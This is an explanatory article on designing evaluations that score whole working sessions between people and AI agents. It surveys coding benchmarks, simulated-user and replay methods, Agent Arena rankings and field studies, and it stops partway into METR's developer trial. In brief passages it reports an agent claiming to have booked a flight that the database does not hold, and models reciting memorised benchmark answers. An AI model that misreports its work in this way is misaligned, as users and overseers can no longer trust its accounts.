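# Designing evaluations that score whole working sessions with AI

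## What a working session is

A working session is a connected series of exchanges in which a person and an AI system work towards one or more goals. Large language models (LLMs), which power assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made such sessions an ordinary part of professional life. The person asks for something, reads the response, corrects it, reconsiders what they want, and ends with a piece of work to keep or discard. Evaluations of these models have mostly been simpler, scoring one response to one complete request. Scoring a whole session is harder, mainly because the person's later messages depend on what the model did earlier, so a fixed list of questions cannot replace the person.

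Most of the evidence comes from programming, where software records sessions in bulk. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, with more than 229,000 user messages, or about 13 per session. Findings about code may not apply to law, medicine or finance, where a deliverable rarely comes with a pass-or-fail test.

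### An example in eight turns

Suppose a developer who looks after an online shop asks an AI system, "The export is slow, can you fix it?" The shop has two exports, one for orders and one for invoices. The system picks the order export, reads the code and rewrites the database query behind it. In her second message, the developer says she meant the invoices. The system restores the old query, finds that the invoice export makes a separate database call for every invoice, and merges the calls into one. In her third message, she asks how the new query treats cancelled orders, and she is satisfied with the explanation. She then runs the shop's tests and reports in her fourth message that one failed, and the system fixes the fault.

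In her fifth message she changes the task, asking for exports to run overnight and arrive by e-mail. The system starts to install a new scheduling library. She stops it halfway and, in message six, tells it to use the scheduler the shop already has. She asks for tests of the overnight job in message seven and a summary of all the changes in message eight. In the end she keeps the faster query and deletes the overnight job, which she has decided to write herself.

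Each of her messages, together with everything the system does before her next one, makes up a *turn*. A single turn can contain dozens of steps, such as opening files and running commands. The full record of the session, including messages, tool calls and their results, is the *transcript*. The code change at the end is the *deliverable*, which in other jobs might be a report or a plan. The AI system is an *agent*, a language model that acts through tools. The software that gives the model its tools and runs it is the *harness*. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and harness together. It also separates the transcript from the state of the world afterwards. For example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

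*Steering* is anything the user does that changes what the agent does next. The developer's second message is steering, and so are the interruption and the new requirement. Steering that objects to the agent's work is also *pushback*. Her fifth message is not pushback, because the agent had done nothing wrong when she changed the job. An evaluation that counted it as a complaint would penalize the agent for her change of mind. Users often behave this way. Baumann and colleagues label some users "vague requesters" and others "mind changers", and they found pushback or an interruption on about half of all prompts. They also found that only 59% of the code that agents wrote remained in what users finally saved.

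To test a different agent on the same job, evaluators would need the developer again, but she now knows where the fault was. They therefore often use a *simulated user*, a program (usually another language model) that plays the human's part. They may also use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades the deliverable or the transcript.

### Why response scores do not add up

Someone grading the example one response at a time might fail three of the eight responses: the wrong export, the change that broke a test, and the unwanted library. Five out of eight sounds poor, but the developer still got her fast invoice export. The same grader would give full marks to the tests for the overnight job, which she threw away.

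A little arithmetic makes the point more general. Take sessions of 20 turns, and let each response be acceptable with probability 0.95, whatever happened before it. The chance that a session contains no bad response is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

So a model with a response score of 95% gets through barely one session in three without a fault. Now add a user who notices and repairs 90% of the bad responses. A turn then leaves lasting damage with probability 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and the share of sessions that end well is

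0.995^20 ≈ 0.90.

The user makes about one correction per session, because 5% of the 20 responses are bad. With a less attentive user, who repairs only half of the bad responses, about 60% of sessions end well. The response score is 95% in all three cases, so the differences between 36%, 60% and 90% of sessions ending well come entirely from the user.

In the same calculation, if the response score rises from 95% to 98% and the user is still careful, good endings rise only from 90% to 96%, but corrections fall from one per session to 0.4. With careful users, then, much of the benefit of a better model is saved effort, which an evaluation that looks only at deliverables will miss. Designers of spoken dialogue systems already weighed success against the cost of the dialogue in the PARADISE method of 1997. Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluations at Work*, go further and argue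 that the user's and the model's contributions become so entangled that it is "impossible to cleanly attribute performance to either party".

Even "acceptable" is hard to define when the marker sees one reply at a time. Ding and Tan (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Interaction*, give an invented case in which a beginner asks why a program plays no sound. One model replies that variables must remain consistent across the program. The other tells the beginner which two names to compare. When the beginner says they don't understand, the first model restates the principle and the second explains how to find the two lines. A marker judging correctness could pass all four replies, although only the second model's conversation is likely to end with the program playing sound.

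The calculation's weakest assumption is that turns are independent. Anthropic uses the same multiplication for repeated attempts at a task, where an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 0.75^3, or about 42%, chance of succeeding three times in a row. That is reasonable when each attempt starts fresh, but turns in a session share a history. If 95% of responses are good, the share of 20-turn sessions without a bad response could be anywhere from zero, if every session has exactly one, to 95%, if the bad responses are all concentrated in the same 5% of sessions.

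Errors probably do carry over from one turn to the next. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models in eight-turn coding conversations with growing requirements. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of tasks lost some behaviour that had worked earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes when their own past mistakes are in the context, an effect it calls "self-conditioning", and that hiding older turns improved performance. Self-conditioning may be fading, since *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that it disappears when the model reasons at length before answering.

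### Getting lost in conversation

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models perform when the same information arrives in pieces. They took complete instructions from existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers or tests, and split each into "shards". In one school maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will take to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will give three hours, and must then change its answer to five when it learns about the melting.

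A simulated user had all the pieces of the instruction and revealed at most one per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation and rewording it slightly. Whenever the model offered an answer, a program extracted it and scored it using the benchmark's own method. In the conference version, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) report results for 15 models on six kinds of task, including code, database queries and maths, with ten runs per instruction and more than 200,000 conversations. Every model did worse on every task, losing an average of 39% of its original score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, fell from 90% to 64% on maths and from 97% to 44% on database queries.

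Two features of the design make this result hard to dismiss. When the researchers put all the shards into a single message as a list, models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording did not cause the drop. The scoring also favoured the split conversations, since a model could answer at several turns and only its best attempt counted.

The researchers then divided the loss into lost ability and lost reliability. They defined "aptitude" as the 90th percentile of a model's scores over the ten runs of an instruction, and "unreliability" as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled, to roughly 50 points. They concluded that the models could still do the tasks but no longer did them reliably.

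This split between aptitude and reliability needs careful interpretation, because four of the six tasks are pass-or-fail. If a model solves such a task in six runs out of ten, its 90th percentile score is 100 and its 10th is 0, which counts as perfect aptitude and total unreliability. A fall from ten successes to six therefore counts entirely as lost reliability. Still, most of the tasks stayed within the models' reach, so starting a fresh conversation with all the requirements in one message is often better than continuing a bad one. In the failed conversations, models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on their own wrong answers. The agent that optimised the wrong export did the first two.

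The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, so its scores are out of date. Tack, Laban and Neville updated the experiment in July 2026 in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, using a simulated user who changes course as well as revealing details. They built each conversation backwards from a benchmark task, so the last turn always arrives at the original task and the original marking still applies. Along the way, the user may reveal a detail, revise one, or switch from a related task. The full version does each of these twice, which makes up to seven turns. GPT 5.5 solved the following percentages of tasks.

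| What the user does | Maths | Database queries | Document search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the whole task at once | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Reveals details over turns | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Revises details | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Switches task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Does all three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Revealing details over several turns now lowers maths scores by three points, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had lost 26. Some of that difference must be progress, though the newer test also splits its problems into fewer pieces. Switching tasks now causes the largest drop in maths and database queries. The software column covers only 50 tasks, so the fall from 86 to 80 is a difference of three tasks, which is too few to read much into. The 46 for document search is odd, since adding revisions and switches should not make the task easier.

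Three other models, including GPT 5.1, scored zero on software repair in the full version. Tack and colleagues attribute these scores to agents using up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn. They doubled the limit for two models that reached it more readily, and one of them, DeepSeek V3.2, scored 76% with or without the changes of course. Such a zero reflects the harness's tool-call limit at least as much as a failure to follow the user.

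*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test with more discouraging results. It reused 414 of the original split tasks in September 2026 with eight models, several of them small. Average accuracy was 91.7% when the task came in one message and 55.4% when it was spread over several turns. On code, the loss had nearly disappeared for some models. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 96% to 93%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 98% to 95%. On database queries the loss was as large as ever, but five of the eight models, despite very different strengths, each solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks. Such similar scores suggest that the set-up, which marked only the final response, limited the results as much as the models' abilities did.

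Their more useful finding is that accuracy fell by a further 8 points when the user proposed a change and then withdrew it, which should have no effect. In one conversation, the user suggested raising a worker's pay from $0.80 to $0.90 per task, then rejected the idea, and GPT-5.6 Luna calculated with $0.90 anyway. Even harmless clarifying questions from the user lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

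Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it, which they argue larger models alone cannot close. They propose using a second model to turn the user's messages into explicit instructions. Tack and colleagues tested GPT 5.5 by restating exactly what the user currently wanted at every turn. In the database conversations with task switches, this raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the full task was stated at once. Difficulty working out what the user wanted explains about two thirds of the loss here, and the rest remains even when the model is told. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, found at least one model that kept nearly all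 of its single-message performance.

The simulated users in the main runs of these split-task experiments never tell the model that its answer is wrong. They supply information and change their minds on schedule, so the scores should be compared with the 36% in the calculation above, which assumes that nobody corrects errors, and not with the 90%. Even when users do object, models may still perform worse than they do with full instructions. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), the simulated user inspects and criticises the agent's work, but the strongest models still solved only about half as many coding tasks as they did with full instructions.

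## Choosing the question and checking existing benchmarks

The strongest models in *SWE-INTERACT* have two scores on coding tasks, one for work from full instructions and another, about half as high, for work with a critical user. Both scores are accurate, but they answer different questions. The first step in designing an evaluation is therefore to decide which claim the score should support. There are four main candidates:

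- (a) what the model can do alone, given a complete request
- (b) what a person and the model achieve together
- (c) how much burden the model puts on its user, who has to write, read, check and correct
- (d) how much the work gains over doing it without AI

The developer's session with the slow invoice export gives very different results on (a) to (d). If she had written out everything she wanted at the start, the agent would probably have fixed the export in one go, so the model does well on (a). The pair does well on (b), because she ends up with a fast export. The session looks poor on (c), since she had to correct the choice of export, report a broken test and stop the agent from installing a library. For (d), suppose the session took her 90 minutes, but she had seen the same fault before and could have fixed it herself in an hour. Using the AI then took her half an hour longer. A newcomer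 to the shop might have typed the same eight messages and saved most of a day.

A transcript therefore cannot establish (d) without a comparison with people working without AI, which benchmarks rarely include. It is also easy to mistake (b) for (d). If a pair succeeds on 85% of tasks and the same people succeed on 84% alone, the AI has added little. Claim (c) needs a user, or a program standing in for one. Only (a) needs no user, which helps explain why so many benchmarks measure it.

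### Many steps or many requests

Benchmark descriptions use "multi-turn" to mean two different things, which *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. The first is "agent-environment multi-turn" evaluation, often shortened to "agentic". The agent opens files, runs commands, edits and tests, perhaps hundreds of times, but the request never changes. The second is interactive evaluation, where the request changes as the user answers questions, objects and adds requirements.

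An agentic run is a single turn, even if it takes all night, so a benchmark described as having long or multi-step tasks may contain no interaction with a user.

### Fixed requests without a user

In the most familiar kind of benchmark, the agent receives a complete request and works until it finishes or runs out of time. A scorer then examines the result. This kind of benchmark supports claim (a).

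SWE-bench, released in 2023, set the pattern for coding benchmarks. Each task pairs a real fault report, or "issue", from the code-sharing site GitHub with the change that fixed it. The agent sees the issue and the code from before the fix. Its work must then pass every one of a set of hidden tests, which includes tests that the old code failed and tests that it already passed. In 2024 OpenAI asked engineers to review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure in announcements of new models.

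OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, for two reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). One was that the tests often rejected correct work. Engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One problem's tests required a function called get_annotation, but that name wasn't in the issue. Another problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

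The other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the answers during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem text. Gemini 3 Flash recited one task and its solution when given only the task's ID.

These two issues left very little room for scores to improve. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500. If all the other problems were sound, an agent that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible.

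OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken. Engineers who reviewed the tasks judged 34.1% to be broken, including 9.4% whose main fault was overly lax tests. By their count, an agent that solved every sound task and passed every lax one would score about 75%, so a score of 80.3% must include some tasks where the agent guessed an unstated requirement, met it by luck or remembered it.

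OpenAI's explanation for the broken tasks is relevant to session evaluations because it traces the problem to missing conversations. People wrote the original issues and fixes while working together, "often through long back-and-forths", so the issue text rarely contains everything the tests check. Without those conversations, the details people had settled in them became hidden requirements. In the get_annotation problem, for example, the agent couldn't ask anyone what to call the function.

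Terminal-Bench gives an agent a job to do on a command line and checks the outcome with tests. Its maintainers replace ageing tasks. Terminal-Bench lists Claude Fable 5 at 83.1% on version 2.1 in June 2026 and at 33.8% on version 3.0, which came out in July. The model had not become worse in between, so a score means very little without a version number. For version 4.0, the maintainers removed eight more tasks, including two that all the newest models solved every time and two whose solutions had become public. That leaves 66, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*.

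DeepSWE uses long engineering tasks written for the benchmark, which should reduce contamination. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) compared five recent models, of which Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first on DeepSWE, ahead of GPT-6 Sol. Artificial Analysis's *Coding Agent Index* gives equal weight to DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a set of questions about codebases. A buyer who chooses a model by that index is relying mostly on tests that don't involve a user.

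Two benchmarks take the same approach outside programming. GDPval covers 44 occupations. Experts write its tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade each deliverable as a whole. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects and compares the agent's deliverable with the professional's. Human grading suits work without a pass-or-fail test, though OpenAI describes the GDPval approach as "resource-intensive". Such results don't establish (d), though people sometimes read them as evidence for it. An agent that matches an accountant's report from a complete brief might still slow the accountant down if writing the brief and checking the figures takes longer than doing the report.

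### Simulated users

A second group of benchmarks adds a simulated user. In τ-bench (Yao et al., 2024), the agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline, using a rulebook and tools for reading and changing a database. A language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see, such as to exchange one item in an order and keep the rest. When the conversation ends, the scorer compares the database with the state it should be in.

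Its successor, τ²-bench, adds telephone support, where the customer also has to take some of the actions. For example, the agent cannot turn off flight mode on the customer's phone, so it has to talk the customer through it. A failure could then come from a wrong diagnosis or a poor explanation. To tell these apart, the benchmark also runs tasks in which the agent controls everything itself.

In both versions, the customer's goal is fixed before the first message, and the agent learns more about it during the conversation. The customer doesn't edit a deliverable or decide halfway through that a different one would be better. These benchmarks are closer to testing (a) through a conversation than to testing what a professional and a model achieve together.

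Ambig-SWE applies a similar idea to code. It takes issues from SWE-bench Verified, removes detail, and gives the full version to a simulated user, who reveals requirements when the agent asks. The agent also attempts the vague issue without anyone to ask, so the difference between the two scores measures how much asking helps. The benchmark has the same flawed tests and contamination as SWE-bench Verified, and a model that remembers the original issue has less need to ask. HiL-Bench tests the related skill of knowing when help is needed.

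In *REALCLI*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 101 command-line tasks, once with a full specification and once with a scripted user who releases information, changes constraints and sometimes makes unsafe requests. Across 33 combinations of model and harness, overall pass rates were about the same with the user as without, whereas in *SWE-INTERACT* they halved. The benchmarks differ in both their tasks and their users, so it is hard to know which explains the different results, but a designer should not assume that adding a user will lower scores by any particular amount.

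RealCLI also scores how agents treat the user, such as whether they disclose risks and follow revised instructions. No combination scored above 37.6% when task success was multiplied by this collaboration score. The scoring is strict because a type of situation earns credit only if the agent handles it perfectly at least 75% of the time. An agent that handled every type perfectly 74% of the time would get zero.

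Collaborative Gym departs further from the customer-service pattern by letting the person and the agent both act at any time on shared work. It accepts real or simulated users and can measure the joint result of user and agent against that of an agent working alone, so it is one of the few benchmarks that can compare (b) with (a). Its weakness is that it covers only three predefined tasks, as Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) point out in *KOLAB*.

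Simulated users make (b) and (c) cheap to estimate, but the accuracy of the estimates depends on how realistic the simulation is. If a simulated user never tires of reading, the estimates will understate the burden of working with a long-winded agent.

### Replays of recorded sessions

A replay starts from a recording of a real session. The evaluators restore the code to its state at the start of that session, send the original opening request to a new agent, and have a simulated user with the original person's aims respond to the new agent. In SWE-Together, a judge marks the final code against a list of goals, and the evaluators separately count how often the simulated user had to correct the agent. Replays therefore address both (b) and (c).

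Wu and colleagues tested seven models on 109 tasks in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 came first, passing 63% of its runs with 1.38 corrections per run, and MiniMax-2.7 came last, passing 40% with 2.17. For comparison, the code from the original sessions passed on 78% of the tasks where the researchers could extract it. A new agent could score higher than that, because some of the extracted code was incomplete and some of the original solutions had faults that the agent could avoid.

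They ran every task twice, and Opus 4.8 passed both runs on 52% of tasks. If all tasks were equally hard and the runs independent, its single-run pass rate of 63% would give about 40% (0.63 × 0.63). The actual figure is higher because some tasks are easy for the model and others are nearly impossible. τ-bench popularised this kind of consistency score, which is more useful than the single-run rate for judging how far a user can rely on an agent.

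The count of corrections adds little to the pass rate. Across the seven models the correlation between the two was −0.92, so ranking models by corrections gives almost the same order as ranking them by success. The researchers take this as a sign that better models need less steering. They are probably right, but the correlation also means the data contain few cases where (b) and (c) disagree. Kim and colleagues found a mild disagreement when they replayed 58 sessions with newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 met 65.3% of the goals and Claude Sonnet 5.5 met 65.1%, while the simulated user sent 6.4 messages to Opus and 6.7 to Sonnet. With one run per task, that difference is too small to be a basis for choosing a model.

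They also found that a model's rank could change with the kind of session. GPT-6 Sol ranked first of five models on the 35 tasks where the user's later requests did not depend on events during the work, but fourth on the 23 tasks where they did, such as when a failed test led to a new request. These groups are small, but the results suggest that the best model for fixed requests may be a poor choice when requests depend on how the work goes.

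Replays cover only a narrow range of real use. Wu and colleagues started with 11,260 recorded sessions and kept fewer than 1%. They needed public code they could restore and an outcome they could check, and they excluded work that depended on live services. They also dropped sessions in which the person had written most of the final change, where the agent may have been least useful. Because both the code and the sessions are public, future models may be trained on them, as earlier models were on SWE-bench.

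### Rankings from real users' sessions

Agent Arena avoids simulation by using people who bring their own tasks. The Arena website assigns each session a model at random, without identifying it, and the person works with it for as long as they like. In one week around the June 2026 launch, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks, and about 26% of them involved writing and debugging code. Much of the rest was research, planning, documents and images, so Agent Arena is one of the few large sources of evidence about sessions outside programming.

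Random assignment is what makes the comparison fair. If users picked their own models, the strongest might receive the hardest jobs and look worse for it. With assignment by lot, difficult jobs and demanding users reach every model about equally often. For an outcome Y, such as whether the user confirms that the task is done, the effect of model m among M models is

effect(m) = E[Y | m] − (1/M) Σⱼ E[Y | j].

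If users confirm success in 60% of sessions with one model and the average across models is 52%, that model's effect is +8 points. The site sometimes switches models during a session to recover from a failed response, which makes the comparison a little less clear.

Arena (2026) currently averages four signals with equal weight: whether users confirm that a task is complete, how much they praise or complain, how well the model responds to steering, and how reliably it runs commands. As of 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered more than a million sessions and 69 models. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5.

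On task completion alone, however, Sonnet 5.5 scored slightly higher than Fable 5.2, by 1,346 to 1,338, so Fable's large overall lead seems to come from the other three signals. Fable's median task cost $33.11, compared with $8.38 for Sonnet. A team that cares mainly about whether the job gets done would draw different conclusions from this leaderboard than one that cares about how pleasant the session is.

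Two of Arena's signals had problems that more sessions would not have solved, because the question behind each was badly chosen. Until 30 September 2026, the steering signal measured how often a model fixed a mistake straight after the user corrected it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains that a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, while one that got things right the first time earned no credit. Arena now judges every turn it can, so needing fewer corrections counts in a model's favour. In October it made a similar change to the signal for running commands, which had measured recovery from errors and now counts the errors themselves.

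Agent Arena supports a relative form of (b) and part of (c). It cannot support (d), because it compares each model with other models, not with a person working unaided. It tracks progress poorly, since a model's score can fall when a stronger competitor joins. The sample also includes only people willing to bring their work to a public website, which probably excludes most confidential legal, medical and financial work.

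Kim and colleagues used Agent Arena to check cheaper methods, but they compared only five models, which is too few to make the case for simulated users. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order. Their own replays scored 0.80, SWE-Together's leaderboard 0.60 and DeepSWE, which has no user, 0.53. This is the order one would expect if more realistic users gave more realistic rankings. But with just ten pairs of models to compare, the differences between these scores are small. The replays put one pair in the wrong order and SWE-Together put two. DeepSWE also put two in the wrong order, and it had one tie.

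### What the benchmarks leave out

What people do with an output outside the chat is the hardest thing for any of these benchmarks to measure. Hayati and colleagues recorded the screens of 50 professionals doing their own work with AI, and labelled 692 cases where the person visibly responded to an output. People used the output unchanged in 66% of cases, modified it in 19% and rejected it in 15%. One architect asked Claude for a floor plan and, without complaining in the chat, rebuilt the walls in the design program Revit, keeping the zoning but correcting how people would move around the lobby. An evaluator with only the chat would not see these changes.

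Abandoned work causes a related problem. The developer in the earlier example deleted her overnight job after the session ended. A replay built from her transcript would probably list that job as a goal, and an agent that never built it would lose points. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the goals they use depend on where the recording stopped, which may not be where the user wanted to end up.

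A team choosing a model for jobs it can specify completely may need only the first family, preferably with private tasks from its own field. If team members usually work out what they want as they go, replays and live sessions are more informative, despite their gaps. None of the four families measures what the work would have been like without AI.

| Family | Changing goals | User effort | Work outside the chat | Abandoned work | Self-chosen tasks |
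|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed request: SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE, GDPval, Remote Labor Index | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Simulated user: τ-bench, τ²-bench, Ambig-SWE, HiL-Bench, *SWE-INTERACT*, RealCLI, Collaborative Gym | Partly covered; many only reveal a fixed goal | Mostly left out | Mostly left out; τ²-bench includes the customer's phone | Left out | Left out |
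| Replay: SWE-Together, SWE-WhatIf | Covered where the original user changed course | Messages or corrections only | Left out | Mostly left out | Covered, for public coding projects |
| Real users: Agent Arena | Covered | Complaints and corrections, but not reading or checking | Left out | Partly covered; a silent departure is hard to interpret | Covered |

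## What field studies of professional use add

Field studies come closer than benchmarks to showing what AI adds, because they follow people doing their own jobs. Some researchers record sessions and see what happens to the output. Others decide at random who may use AI, or for which tasks, and compare the results. A cheaper method is to estimate from existing transcripts how long the same work would have taken without AI.

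### Recordings of coding sessions

The developers in SWE-chat use Entire.io, an open-source tool that logs their sessions with coding agents. When a developer makes a commit, which saves a set of changes to the project's history, the tool links that commit to the session and records whether the person or the agent wrote each line. Baumann and colleagues collect these logs from public GitHub projects. Their September 2026 release covers 589 people and 707 projects.

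Because the conversations are linked to commits, researchers can follow the agents' code after a conversation ends. They replay every edit an agent made, mark the lines it introduced and check which of them reached the commit. The commits kept 59.4% of everything the agents wrote, including lines the agents later replaced themselves, and 65.4% of the agents' final versions.

When users steer a lot, it matters how we measure the share of the agent's code they keep. Suppose an agent writes 40 lines and replaces 10 of them at the user's request, and the user then commits 30 of the final 40. She has kept 60% of all the lines the agent wrote (30 of 50) but 75% of its final version (30 of 40). The lower figure is better for measuring wasted effort, and the higher one for measuring how much of the finished work she accepted. In SWE-chat, people deleted about 30% of the agents' lines, which accounted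 for most of the loss. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 of these deletions by hand, and in 92 the code did not reappear in any form.

In the April release, only 44.3% of agents' lines had survived. Survival was 15 points higher in September, but the sample had also changed, so the rise doesn't show that agents improved by that much. The April data came from 205 projects, and 85% of the sessions used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, compared with 69% in September. "Vibe coding", where the agent writes more than 99% of the committed code, also grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months. Users keep 65.0% of the agent's lines when vibe coding and 55.9% when they write part of the code themselves. At those rates, even a complete switch to vibe coding would raise survival by only nine points, so something else must have contributed. It could be better models,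 easier projects or less careful reading, since users who don't read the code have little reason to delete it.

Survival also doesn't measure how well the agent did in the quarter of sessions in which the person wrote all the committed code. In those sessions the agent explained code, looked for bugs or handled version control, and a good explanation produces no lines to count.

In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back on 45.7% of prompts and interrupted on another 4.5%, but these figures need similar care. The language model that labelled the pushback was instructed to count mid-task changes of requirements as corrections, so the total includes developers who simply changed their minds. When the model only had to decide whether a prompt was pushback, it agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 prompts. The pushback rate also depends heavily on the job, reaching 74% for work on user interfaces,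 so two agents may have different rates just because they had different jobs.

Sessions can end well even when developers push back often. An LLM judge gave 87.5% of the SWE-chat sessions at least 50 points out of 100 for success. That share is probably too high, because a session never enters the dataset if the developer abandons all of its output and commits nothing.

Commits can also reveal faults that neither the user nor the agent noticed. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on each project before and after every commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote themselves. Part of this gap may come from the kinds of project people choose to vibe code, and a single type of warning made up a third of the total. Still, a user could end such a session satisfied, and an evaluation based on satisfaction would then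 miss the faults.

These findings all come from open-source developers who adopted a new logging tool early and agreed to publish their sessions. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project. Companies with private code may work quite differently, for instance because their agents have to work with old, undocumented systems.

### Work outside the chat

In programming, the agent and the user change the same files, so a log can track the work. Most other professionals move between a chat and specialist software, and the screen recordings in Hayati and colleagues' Kolab dataset capture both. The 50 participants, from 40 occupations, each recorded two sessions while thinking aloud, for a total of 115 hours. Each task had to require professional knowledge, take at least an hour, involve several dependent steps and end in a deliverable.

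Two annotators then linked each request to the AI's output and to what the person eventually did with it. One participant generated background music with an AI tool and imported the track into a video project, which counts as adoption. Another asked for a video clip of a schoolyard in Zanzibar, found the sound unusable, had no credits left to try again, and gave up on the clip. Users can make either decision without telling the AI.

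Hayati and colleagues also tested how well AI models could recognise these decisions from different records of the session. The models were worse at spotting rejections with only the chat log than with the video, and slightly better at spotting adoptions. The differences are small, but you would expect them if people often reject things silently.

People used about two thirds of outputs unchanged, but the figures vary by profession. Participants doing legal work modified 41% of outputs, about twice the rate in any other field, and adopted 57%. Those in the sciences and in computing and mathematical work adopted 79%. The study had 50 people spread over ten sectors, so a few careful lawyers could produce a gap of that size. Even so, a team that evaluates AI for legal drafting should not rely on the survival rate of code to predict that of contracts.

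The design may also have increased AI use, because participants had to work with Claude and the researchers encouraged them to use it at least five times in the first session and at every step in the second. The adoption figures therefore measure what people do with AI output once they have it, not how often they would otherwise ask for it. Adoption also doesn't show that the output was correct.

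One of the recordings shows how an agent can waste a person's time. A sound designer was adding effects to a promotional video for apartments and asked Claude to find the key moments. Claude spent almost 20 minutes on the analysis and another 10 on a single fragment. By then the designer had finished most of the work they had kept for themselves. "I felt like I had to keep up with Claude," they wrote. Claude became more helpful with smaller jobs, such as finding a particular sound effect, but the video was still unfinished after an hour.

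### How people supervise agents

A company that runs an agent can observe far more sessions than researchers can record, but it usually sees less of what happens to the work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users of Claude Code approve and interrupt the agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had all actions approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

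Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users, which suggests that users who approve everything are still paying attention. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This seems plausible, though experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and people who disliked the tool probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

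So a high interruption rate may mean that the agent is bad or that its user is watching closely. Users also interrupt for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. At least 19% were not complaints about the work, because the user already had enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%). Claude assigned these reasons, and for privacy the researchers could not read the sessions to check them.

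Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes the fall in interventions more encouraging, since people who had merely stopped checking would also intervene less. However, these figures cover only one company's staff using its own product.

The two sources of Claude Code data differ on whether Claude or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked for clarification on about 3% of turns, while users interrupted on 4.5%. The studies cover different users and months, and they may count questions differently. Someone building a simulated user would need to decide which population it should resemble before copying either rate.

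Changes to the product can also make old figures hard to use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, so an approval is very weak evidence that anyone reviewed the request. Auto mode, which lets Claude work for longer without manual review, is now the default on several plans. A study that compared approvals before and after this change would mostly measure the effect of the new default.

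Anthropic adds that, among business customers who have adopted auto mode, the people who use it complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). Auto mode may not be the cause, because productive developers may be more likely to turn it on. Larger samples don't remove this problem. Anthropic's study of user expertise covers about 400,000 sessions, but the users still chose for themselves how to work.

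### METR's trials with developers

Random assignment deals with that problem. The best-known trial comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to an account at the time by the programmer Simon Willison, METR recruited 16 experienced developers in early 2025 who were working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one.

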